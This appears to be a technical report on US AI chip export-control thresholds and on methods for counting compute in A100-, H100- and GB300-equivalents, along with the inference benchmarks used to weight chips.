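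According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, the first version counted a chip as advanced if it met any one of several tests, including a TPP of 2,400, a performance density above 3.2 or a DRAM bandwidth above 1.4 TB/s. A chip could therefore qualify on density alone, without the minimum TPP of 1,600 that 3A090 requires. For example, a quarter of an A100, with a TPP of 1,248 and a density of 6.04, is outside 3A090 but would have counted as advanced.

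The text published by the Senate Banking Committee is closer to the existing rules. It covers products in 3A090 and 4A090 and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It also covers chips that meet any of these tests:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more
- total DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s

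Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* points out that the bandwidth test covers the H20. The "substantially similar" clause would make it harder to design a chip just below a limit, but exporters could no longer be certain how a chip is classified from its performance figures alone.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its annual defence bill on 9 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the act removed from the final bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* records no progress on a stand-alone version since its introduction on 6 November 2025.

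### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in chip exports to China. The original bill, US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had one category of "covered" chips, with the same four tests as the Senate committee's GAIN text. It also covered chips with interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or combined interconnect and DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,700 GB/s. Officials would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence for a covered chip.

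The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered in June for the defence bill, added a category of "restricted" chips for which officials must refuse every licence. The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bipartisan bill led by Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, has the same definitions. A chip falls into a category if it meets any test in the column.

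| Type of test | Covered: notice to Congress | Restricted: no licences |
|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| TPP with performance density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 |
| First marketed after 1 January 2026 | No separate test | TPP of 4,800, 2,400 with density of 1.6, or 1,600 with density of 3.2 |
| Bandwidth (GB/s) | DRAM 1,400, interconnect 1,100, or 1,700 combined | None |

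Both categories exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The June text also excludes CPUs, so server processors such as the Xeon 6980P are clearly not covered. This exclusion avoids much of the trouble that ordinary computers caused for the MTOPS limits.

The upper limits again follow existing products. The 21,000 figure matches the January rule, so the H200 and MI325X would be covered but not restricted. The density limit of 21 is just above the 19.4 of the H100 and H200 and well below Blackwell Ultra's minimum of about 35. The single Blackwell die with slower 4-bit arithmetic would also exceed the limit, with a density of at least 23.

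The date test does more to prevent redesigns. A maker could keep applying for licences to sell the H200, but a new data-centre chip with the same performance would be restricted. New chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory could still avoid restriction, because the restricted category has no bandwidth test. A new version of the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, would be covered but not restricted, however fast its memory.

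The June text also makes the thresholds hard to change. BIS could not revise either definition until 24 months after the Commerce Department sent Congress a required AI strategy, compared with 18 months in the original bill. A revision would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee, consultation with Congress and a finding that it would not harm national security. Between the A100 in 2020 and Blackwell Ultra in 2025, the TPP of Nvidia's leading chip grew about 2.7-fold every two years. At that rate, the limits would fall far behind the best American chips before anyone could adjust them. Supporters of strict controls may welcome this, because it would widen the gap between what Americans and Chinese companies can buy. But the wait would prevent BIS from quickly tightening the definitions if chipmakers found a way around them.

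In July, lawmakers moved to put the act and two other chip measures into the defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A senior House Republican released text containing all three on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it that week. According to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The June text set no end date for its ban on restricted chips.

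## A100-equivalents and H100-equivalents

Forecasters add up different kinds of chips by converting each one into an equivalent number of a familiar chip, usually Nvidia's A100 or H100. A performance threshold only sorts chips into two groups, so it doesn't give a total for a mixed stock.

### The formula

A total in A100-equivalents (A100e) is the sum, over all chip types, of

number of chips × performance of one chip ÷ performance of one A100.

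H100-equivalent (H100e) counts use the H100's performance as the divisor instead. "Performance" can be dense operations per second at a chosen bit width, total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth or any other published quantity that adds up across chips.

Suppose a company owns 2,000 A100s and 1,000 H100s. On dense 16-bit rates, in trillions of operations per second, the totals are:

- 2,000 × 312 ÷ 312 + 1,000 × 989 ÷ 312 ≈ 5,170 A100e
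- 2,000 × 312 ÷ 989 + 1,000 × 989 ÷ 989 ≈ 1,631 H100e

The formula counts ten chips as having ten times the computing power of one. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of essays, objects that ten GPUs each rated at 10 trillion operations per second together deliver less than 100 trillion, because they lose time communicating and some work can't be divided evenly. A total in A100- or H100-equivalents is therefore a better measure of how much hardware exists than of what that hardware could do on one job.

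### Why the A100, and then the H100

The A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip from June 2020 until late 2022, according to Epoch AI. Large systems adopted it slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled data on about 500 large systems, found that the A100's predecessor, the V100, supplied more than 90% of their installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 became the most common chip by 2023.

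The A100 was also a natural unit for studying export controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the October 2022 rule as a ban on chips "equal to or more capable than" the A100. The TPP limit of 4,800 equals 0.96 A100e, so any chip that measures one A100e or more by TPP falls under 3A090.a.

By July 2024, the H100 accounted for more than half of the total performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and the closely related H200. It says it chose the H100 as its reference chip because of this wide use, and that expressing computing power in terms of a reference chip is more intuitive than giving a total in operations per second. Epoch AI was still using H100e in November 2026 to report Google's latest TPU shipments.

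One H100 equals 3.17 A100s by 16-bit rate, 8-bit rate or TPP, so dividing an A100e total by 3.17 gives the H100e total. For the A100s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in early 2022, using the 16-bit rate instead of the 8-bit rate would change the H100e total by only 0.05%. Uncertainty about the number of chips, which Epoch AI puts between 113,423 and 191,482, affects the total far more.

The conversion factor for memory bandwidth depends on the version of the A100. Nvidia sold versions with bandwidths of 1,555, 1,935 and 2,039 GB/s, so one H100 equals 2.15, 1.73 or 1.64 A100s, respectively.

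### Epoch AI's 8-bit definition

Epoch AI calculates a chip's weight in H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) has about 2.3 times that rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that 8-bit numbers are now common for both inference and training at the major labs. It acknowledges that using other bit widths, or TPP, can give different ratios between chips, but argues that the choice usually doesn't matter.

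The argument holds when the chip and the reference chip both double their rates each time the bit width halves. The ratios change only when one chip's rate rises by more or less than a factor of two.

Most of the chips in Epoch AI's sales data scale this way, at least between 16 and 8 bits. Nvidia's B300 (Blackwell Ultra) is a large exception because it does not scale this way at 4 bits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300 already accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling when the database launched. Each B300 counts as 1.5 times as many H100e by TPP as by 8-bit rate. That gap is about as large as the uncertainty in Epoch AI's sales estimates, most of which have a 90% interval reaching a factor of 1.5 above and below the median.

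The A100 and H100 also differ in the 8-bit formats they support. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only integers, while the H100 has an 8-bit floating-point mode, the kind developers use for training. For a developer who trains at 8 bits on H100s but has to use 16 bits on A100s, each H100 has 1,979 ÷ 312 = 6.3 times the peak rate of an A100, twice the usual conversion factor.

### 16-bit rates

Pilz and colleagues compared systems by their dense 16-bit rates because developers changed number formats during the study period, 2019 to 2025. Training had mostly moved from 32 to 16 bits by 2019 and was moving to 8 bits by 2025. Counting each system at its fastest format would have exaggerated the performance of systems from the early 2020s, which supported 8-bit arithmetic that few developers then used for training. It would also have built into the forecasts an assumption that formats will keep getting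 shorter.

Pilz and colleagues concede that a 16-bit basis has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the speed companies gained by switching to 8 bits. They found mostly similar growth trends either way. They still used the fastest rate, at 32, 16 or 8 bits, to decide which systems were large enough to include.

Epoch AI used to base its H100e on 16-bit performance. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converted Nvidia chips and TPUs by their 16-bit rates. The later change to 8 bits made almost no difference to A100s and H100s, but it halved the weight of some older chips. For example, 100,000 TPU v4s are 27,800 H100e on the 2024 basis and 13,900 on the current one. Anyone who plots both counts on one graph could mistake the change of definition for a loss of hardware.

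### TPP and the AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, converts chips to H100e in proportion to their TPP, taking the H100's TPP as about 15,800. It counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4, limits set just below the A100's values. Read literally, these limits exclude Nvidia's H20 (TPP 2,368) and Google's TPU v5e (about 3,150), both of which Epoch AI counts.

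Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast measures chip improvement by 16-bit rates, which are about 1 quadrillion operations per second for the H100, 2.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B200 and a projected 6 quadrillion for its successor. Using 16-bit rates agrees with the TPP definition for the H100 and B200, whose TPP is the same at 16 and 8 bits, but would understate the TPP of a chip with unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

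Dean treats TPP as most relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference, but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI agents a company could run.

Forecasts now generally use H100e. *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows an estimate of 64.8 million H100e from only three forecasters. If both figures use peak arithmetic performance, that estimate equals about 205 million A100e, the older unit, and Dean's 100 million H100e equals about 317 million A100e.

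The two forecasts are for almost the same date, but a reader can't tell how far they disagree without comparing their definitions of H100e. In the extreme case where the world's stock is all B300s, 100 million H100e counted by TPP would be 67 million counted by 8-bit rate.

The choice can even reverse a ranking. In a study of performance per dollar, Epoch AI used TPP instead of its usual 8-bit rate. For the last quarter of 2025, it put the GB200, the earlier Blackwell product, at 1.76 times the H100, and the GB300, which contains the B300, at 2.33 times. By this measure, the GB300 gave 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. But the two have the same rates at 16 and 8 bits, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the GB300 cost about 13% more. For a developer who doesn't use 4-bit arithmetic, the GB300 therefore gave about 12% less performance per dollar.

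### One fleet, four totals

Suppose a fleet contains 1,000 each of the A100, H100, TPU v4, TPU v7 and B300. These are the makers' published figures, with arithmetic rates in trillions of dense operations per second. The A100 is the 40 GB version, the H100 is the SXM version, and the B300 figures are for GB300 systems.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
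| A100 | 312 | 624 | 4,992 | 1,555 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | 4,400 | 1,200 |
| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 36,912 | 7,380 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 |

Dividing each figure by the A100's and multiplying by 1,000 gives the contribution of each group of chips in A100e, rounded here to the nearest hundred.

| 1,000 of each | By 16-bit rate | By 8-bit rate | By TPP | By memory bandwidth |
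|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| H100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,200 |
| TPU v4 | 900 | 400 | 900 | 800 |
| TPU v7 | 7,400 | 7,400 | 7,400 | 4,700 |
| B300 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 5,100 |
| **Total A100e** | **20,500** | **20,000** | **24,500** | **13,800** |

The H100 and TPU v7 each have the same weight in all three arithmetic columns because their rates double from 16 to 8 bits, as the A100's does.

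The TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its weight is halved in the 8-bit column. This lowers the total by only 2% here, because TPU v4s are a small part of the fleet. If all 5,000 chips were TPU v4s, the total would fall from 4,400 to 2,200 A100e. The weight of AMD's MI250X is also halved, because it performs 383 trillion operations per second at either width.

The fairer weight depends on how the owner uses the chips. The 16-bit weight suits training as it was done when the TPU v4 was new. For running models at 8 bits, the lower weight reflects the chip's disadvantage in peak arithmetic, though shorter numbers still save memory and fetch time. Both weights are based on peak rates, but *TPU v4* (2023) reports that the chip was faster than the A100 in practice.

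TPP gives the largest total because the B300's fast 4-bit mode raises its TPP by half. This adds about 4,000 A100e, which is the whole difference between the TPP and 16-bit totals. Calculating TPP only at 8 bits and above would bring the total back to 20,500.

Counting the 4-bit mode makes sense for an operator who runs models at 4 bits, but the other chips' conversion weights should then be reconsidered too. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic and would have to run such a model at its 8-bit rate, so one B300 is worth 15,000 ÷ 1,979 = 7.6 H100s. TPP gives 3.8, a compromise that isn't exact for either 4-bit or 8-bit users.

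Counting by memory bandwidth gives a total a third lower than counting by 16-bit arithmetic. Chipmakers have increased bandwidth more slowly than arithmetic speed, so each newer chip counts as fewer A100s by this measure. The total also depends on the version of the A100. It would be about 10,800 if both the fleet's A100s and the reference chip were the 80 GB SXM version.

### Changing the reference chip

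Using the H100 instead of the A100 as the reference chip divides every weight by the same number. This changes the total but preserves the ratio between any two chips or fleets measured in the same way.

Summit, the largest system in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019, had 27,648 V100s, each performing 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Colossus, the largest in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s. At 16-bit precision, Summit comes to about 11,100 A100e or 3,500 H100e, and Colossus to about 634,000 A100e or 200,000 H100e. Colossus is 57 times as large in either unit.

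The choice of reference chip doesn't affect ratios, so an author can replace an ageing one without redoing any research, as long as every figure in the series is converted. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a proposal for metering computing power, treats the H100 as a replaceable baseline for this reason.

Totals measured against an older chip can be far larger than the number of physical chips. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of 2030 would perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> 16-bit operations per second with two million chips. That is 20 million H100e or 64 million A100e, so the A100e total would be 32 times the actual number of chips.

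Some analysts have started to use newer chips as the reference unit. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares products with the B300 by both processing performance and memory bandwidth. A B300-equivalent (B300e) is easy for today's chip buyers to picture, but its conversion into older units depends heavily on the measure. One B300e is 2.5 H100e by 16-bit or 8-bit rate, 3.8 by TPP and 2.4 by memory bandwidth. Without a stated measure, 100,000 B300e could mean anything from about 240,000 to 380,000 H100e.

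The table shows the same mixed fleet in three units. The last column gives the B300s' share of the total, which is the same in every unit.

| Measure | A100e | H100e | B300e | B300s' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate | 20,500 | 6,500 | 2,600 | 39% |
| 8-bit rate | 20,000 | 6,300 | 2,500 | 40% |
| TPP | 24,500 | 7,700 | 2,000 | 49% |
| Memory bandwidth | 13,800 | 6,400 | 2,700 | 37% |

Comparisons between measures depend on the reference chip, because that chip counts as one on every measure, whatever its strengths. TPP gives the highest total in A100e and the lowest in B300e. In A100e, the fleet seems to have much less memory bandwidth than arithmetic, while in H100e the two are almost equal. The A100 has a lot of memory bandwidth for its arithmetic speed, so newer chips score lower on bandwidth than on arithmetic when measured against it. Shares don't depend on the reference chip,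 and neither do totals in the original units, such as operations or gigabytes per second.

The choice of measure can also affect whether a cluster exceeds a legal limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines one H100e as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,824. The two are equivalent for the H100, but five B300s come to 12.6 H100e by 16-bit rate, below the draft's limit of 16, and 19.0 by TPP, above it. The draft bases cluster totals on the sum of the chips' TPP, so the five B300s would exceed the limit.

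### What a published figure has to state

Another person can reproduce a total in A100e or H100e only if its author gives the following:

- The reference chip's version and the value used for it. The H100 on a PCIe card has a dense 16-bit rate of about 756 trillion operations per second, 24% below the SXM version. Nvidia also rates the B300 about 10% lower in its eight-GPU servers than in GB300 racks.
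- The measure and number format, including whether an 8-bit rate is for floating-point or whole numbers. The B300 runs 8-bit whole numbers at a small fraction of its 8-bit floating-point rate. The author also needs a rule for chips that lack the chosen format.
- Whether rates are dense. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* halves any rate that a maker gives only with sparsity, and requires the same convention for the reference chip and every other chip. Dividing the TPU v7's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's sparse one would give 1.2 instead of 2.3.
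- How operations are counted. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that some people count a multiply-and-add as one operation and others as two.
- Which devices are included, by name or by a rule such as Dean's minimum TPP.
- What one unit is. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* says that it counts GPU dies, but it also counts an NVL72 rack as 72 GPUs. Each of those GPUs has two dies, so in practice it counts packages.
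- The cut-off date and the status of the chips. The *Compute Index* separates deployed chips from those being installed or only announced. Epoch AI's sales count aims to cover chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running, and does not subtract retired ones.
- The number of chips of each type, with a range, and how the author estimated it. In an earlier count, Epoch AI assumed for simplicity that every Nvidia AI chip sold in 2022 was an A100 and every one sold from 2023 to mid-2024 was an H100. Without the numbers for each type, nobody can convert the total to a different measure later.

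## Weighting chips by measured or modelled workloads

The share of its peak rate that a chip delivers varies with the task, the software, the memory and the links between chips. A conversion based on peak rates does not account for this variation. Analysts can instead weight each chip by the work it does, either measured on real hardware or estimated with a model of the workload.

### Utilisation and software

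For training, engineers call this share model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = tokens processed per second × operations needed per token ÷ peak dense operations per second.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 30 billion weights needs about 180 billion operations per token. If an H100 processes 2,200 tokens a second, it performs 396 trillion useful operations per second, which is 40% of its 16-bit peak. Well-optimised training typically reaches 35–50% of peak, and less careful training can be as low as 10–20%. The share can fall below 1% when a chip generates text for a single user, because memory limits the chip's speed.

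Differences in utilisation between chips distort a count in H100-equivalents, but equally low utilisation across all chips does not. If an H100 reaches 40% utilisation and another chip with the same peak rate reaches only 30%, the second chip does the work of 0.75 H100s but counts as one.

Software causes some of the largest differences. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May. The hardware was the same, and the 19-fold gain came from three changes to an open-source program for running models. The size of the gain mostly reflects how poor the February software was. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises customers to treat a gap between measured and theoretical speed as a sign that the software needs more work.

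A chip's output also depends on the equipment around it. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested a server with eight of Nvidia's B300s on recorded coding sessions. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), adding shared flash storage for earlier context raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the work of reading prompts went into recalculating context the system had already processed. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had a reason to choose a test that shows its value.

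### The size of the group

Fast links let a group of chips split one copy of a model among them. Here "B300" means Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU in an eight-GPU server, and "GB300" means the same GPU in a 72-GPU rack.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 800 GB at 4 bits each. The table spreads them evenly over three groups of chips, assuming 288 GB of memory for each Blackwell Ultra. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so the example uses two.

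| Group | Total memory (GB) | Left for context, per chip (GB) | Time to read all weights once (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,280 | 30 | 14.9 |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 | 188 | 12.5 |
| 72 GB300s | 20,736 | 277 | 1.4 |

A GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but nine times as much room for users' conversations, because the weights take up most of the H100's memory. The larger group also reads the weights much faster, since each chip reads only a small part. Models like this one use only some of their weights for each token, but serving many users at once uses nearly all of them. The last column then gives the minimum time per token, so the eight B300s cannot give each user more than about 80 tokens per second.

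Real systems lose some of this advantage because a larger group has to exchange more data, but what remains can still be large. Wing cites a measurement by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, in which Nvidia's B200 generated 941 tokens per second per GPU in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. Weighting by peak rates would count each GPU almost equally in the two systems.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

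Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026 to capture these effects. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

The Index applies the same modelled workloads to every chip, so differences in score come from the hardware and how it is connected. The workloads are agentic, meaning a model works through a task over many turns, often calling other software and rereading a growing history. Epoch AI estimates each chip's capacity for this work and expresses it relative to the GB300, which scores 1.

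Capacity depends on how quickly each user needs an answer:

throughput per chip = requests served at once per chip × output speed per request.

Serving more requests at once raises total throughput but slows each response. In an example from Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 31.9 per request. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 160.9 per request. Any single score for a chip therefore depends on the response speed chosen, or on an average over several speeds.

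Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the Index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 and about 1.9 times that of a B300. The table shows the scores implied by these ratios alongside the chips' specifications, all relative to the GB300.

| Chip | Index score | Dense 8-bit rate | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 (groups of 72) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
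| B300 (groups of 8) | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H100 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The H100's score of 0.04 is much lower than a comparison on any single specification would give. The chip has less memory for conversations, reads them more slowly and has no 4-bit arithmetic, and these disadvantages multiply.

A total in GB300-equivalents should be labelled with the basis for the conversion, either the Index or a specification. For example, 100,000 GB300-equivalents match 2.5 million H100s on the Index but only 250,000 by specified 8-bit rate.

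### Comparison with measured results

The GB300's advantage over Nvidia's previous generation is also far larger in measured benchmarks than its 8-bit rate suggests. The H100 has less and slower memory than the H200, so comparisons with the H200 should understate the GB300's advantage over the H100.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replays real coding-agent sessions in its AA-AgentPerf test and counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting set speed targets. In *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Mujtaba reports a 20-fold advantage for the GB300 over Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. The test's main measure is agents per megawatt. If the 20-fold figure uses that measure, the advantage per chip would be roughly 40-fold, because a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200.

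NVIDIA reports that the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX, SemiAnalysis' agentic benchmark, is up to 15 times the H200's with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with Kimi K3, a larger model with 2.8 trillion weights. These are NVIDIA's own figures at the most favourable response speeds. The ratios per chip would be roughly twice as high.

The Index's factor of 25 is thus plausible and may be low for the largest models. But the ratios for two models of the same period differ more than fivefold, so the factor cannot be a fixed property of the two chips.

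### Why agentic capacity grew faster than computing power

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the Index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the same chips' 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power therefore rose by 77%.

A change in the mix of chips can produce this gap even if no chip gets faster. Suppose the world has only H100s and GB300s, and buyers add 640,000 GB300s in a year.

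| | H100s | GB300s | 8-bit computing power (million H100s) | Agentic capacity (million H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 620,000 | 152,000 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| End of year | 620,000 | 792,000 | 2.6 | 20.4 |
| Growth | – | – | 2.6-fold | 4.6-fold |

Each new GB300 adds 2.5 to the first total and 25 to the second. The gap between the two growth rates depends heavily on the starting stock. If that stock had been one million H100s and no GB300s, the same purchases would have raised agentic capacity 17-fold. As the newest chips become most of the stock, the two growth rates should converge, until another generation of chips improves inference more than arithmetic.

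The 4.6-fold figure describes what the chips could do if their owners used all of them for agentic inference, in suitable groups and with good software. In practice, many are used to train models. The figure also does not measure growth in actual use, which depends on demand and on how much computing each task takes.

### What the benchmarks run

**MLPerf** is a family of tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies choose which tests to enter and submit their own results under common rules. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that version 6.0 of the inference suite covered accelerators from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, but that only Nvidia entered every test and Google did not enter its TPU v7. Hart's *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (2026) reports that version 6.1 added agentic tasks and document retrieval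 in September 2026.

A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, sends coding and office tasks to a complete system and reports results at many levels of demand. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the median context in these tasks grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The test compares the model's calls to other software with reference answers, and a separate coding test checks that faster serving has not made the model worse.

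The first Endpoints results show why a chip weight needs to be based on throughput per chip rather than per kilowatt. NVIDIA advertises more than 10 times the throughput per kilowatt for Vera Rubin over GB300 on Kimi K3, at 50 tokens per second per user or more. In the two runs behind this claim, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second and 48 GB300s produced 2,210, a 28-fold difference per chip. The difference is larger per chip than per kilowatt because the Rubin system used about 2.5 times as much power per GPU. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result.

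**InferenceX**, run by SemiAnalysis, has two kinds of test. One uses prompts and answers of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The other, AgentX, replays the pattern of real coding sessions. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* says the sessions come from users of Anthropic's Claude Code who opted in. SemiAnalysis removes the text and code but keeps the length and timing of each request, the context it shares with earlier ones, and any branching into subtasks.

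SemiAnalysis then fills the requests with synthetic text. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes, and demand depends on the number of sessions active at once. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, and *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 has been added. SemiAnalysis publishes the scripts and logs and repeats a test when its configuration changes, so results can change at any time.

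**TEAS** comes from the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC, and Imperial College London, with funding from the British research agency ARIA. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes tasks of natural length, including some in which the model uses other software. The test times the whole system and separates the time spent on the model's calculations from the time spent waiting for tools. It uses accuracy only to confirm that a run finished properly. TEAS covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, and two makers of less conventional designs, Tenstorrent and Cerebras.

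*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that weights based on high-bandwidth memory do not count fast on-chip memory like that of Groq's LPU. A measured workload would capture the speed of such designs. But none of these benchmarks' published lists of makers includes Huawei, so anyone weighting a worldwide stock by benchmark results would have to estimate a large part of it another way.

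### When two chips change places

The B300 and GB300 swap ranks on AgentX depending on response speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives the cost of a million tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro with 4-bit numbers. It estimates almost equal hourly costs, $2.26 for a B300 and $2.31 for a GB300, so differences in cost per token roughly reflect differences in output per chip.

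| Output speed (tokens per second per user) | B300, cost per million tokens | GB300, cost per million tokens | Output of a GB300 relative to a B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $0.037 | $0.009 | 4.2 |
| 111 | $0.073 | $0.028 | 2.7 |
| 151 | $0.121 | $0.179 | 0.7 |

At 70 tokens per second, the GB300 system handled about 530 sessions at once and the B300 system about 12. At 151 tokens per second, the GB300 system handled about one and the B300 system about two. With so few sessions, a large group of chips has little work to divide, and the extra communication probably takes more time than dividing the work saves.

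The exact ratios are less certain than the reversal. SemiAnalysis warns that its figures count only one pool of chips when a system uses separate pools to read prompts and write answers, which would exaggerate that system's output per chip. The Index's ratio of 1.9 lies within the measured range, but an analyst could justify any ratio from 0.7 to 4.2 by choosing the response speed.

Number format can also change a ranking. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPU v7 is the cheapest option for running the model GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. Nvidia's chips are cheaper than the TPU when they run the model at 4 bits, with some loss of quality.

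These rankings depend on each chip's cost as well as its output, so they are not chip weights. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays $1.03 an hour to own and run a TPU v7. At that cost, a TPU v7 would match a GB300's cost per token with only 45% of the GB300's output.

### Use in law

An exporter can calculate total processing performance (TPP) from a datasheet, but a benchmark result requires a working chip, mature software and a choice of model. It can also become outdated within weeks. If officials had set a limit on Qwen3.5 output and approved the MI355X on its February result, the buyer would have had a chip 19 times as fast by May.

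Makers already tune their systems for benchmarks. Shan and colleagues report that when the TPU v7 beat the GB300 on one AgentX test, Nvidia had engineers and AI agents work nights and weekends to improve its result. Its first new submission was still 1.64 times worse per dollar. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, count more than 70 changes to public software made with the benchmark as a target, and argue that most also help real users. This kind of tuning is often good for buyers.

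An export limit would instead give a maker seeking a licence a reason to want a low score, which it could get by submitting poor software and improving it after the sale. Officials would also have to guess how the buyer will connect the chips, since the same GPU can be several times as productive in a rack of 72 as in a server of eight.

A modelled index avoids some of these problems because regulators could calculate it from specifications and fix the formula in law. They would still have to choose a workload, and switching between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 changes the GB300's advantage more than fivefold. Regulators would do better to use benchmarks and performance models to test whether existing specification limits miss something important, such as how many chips can be linked in one group. They could then limit that specification directly.

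### Use in forecasting, and separate weights

Forecasters can revise their weights, so software changes are less of an obstacle for them. An inference weight also lets them compare supply and demand in the same units. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand at today's prices is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and is growing about 10-fold a year. If supply grows 2.6-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply rises 3.8-fold a year. If supply grows 4.6-fold, the ratio rises 2.2-fold. However, the demand estimate is very uncertain and includes non-agentic work.

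A forecaster comparing years has to apply the same version of the weights to every year. Rescoring only the newest chips after a software improvement would make better software look like additional hardware.

Reports should give training and inference weights separately whenever the two would lead to noticeably different answers. For example, a comparison between a company with 100,000 H100s and one with 20,000 GB300s could change depending on which weights are used.

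| | 100,000 H100s | 20,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Training, by 8-bit rate (in H100s) | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Agentic inference, by the Index (in H100s) | 100,000 | 500,000 |

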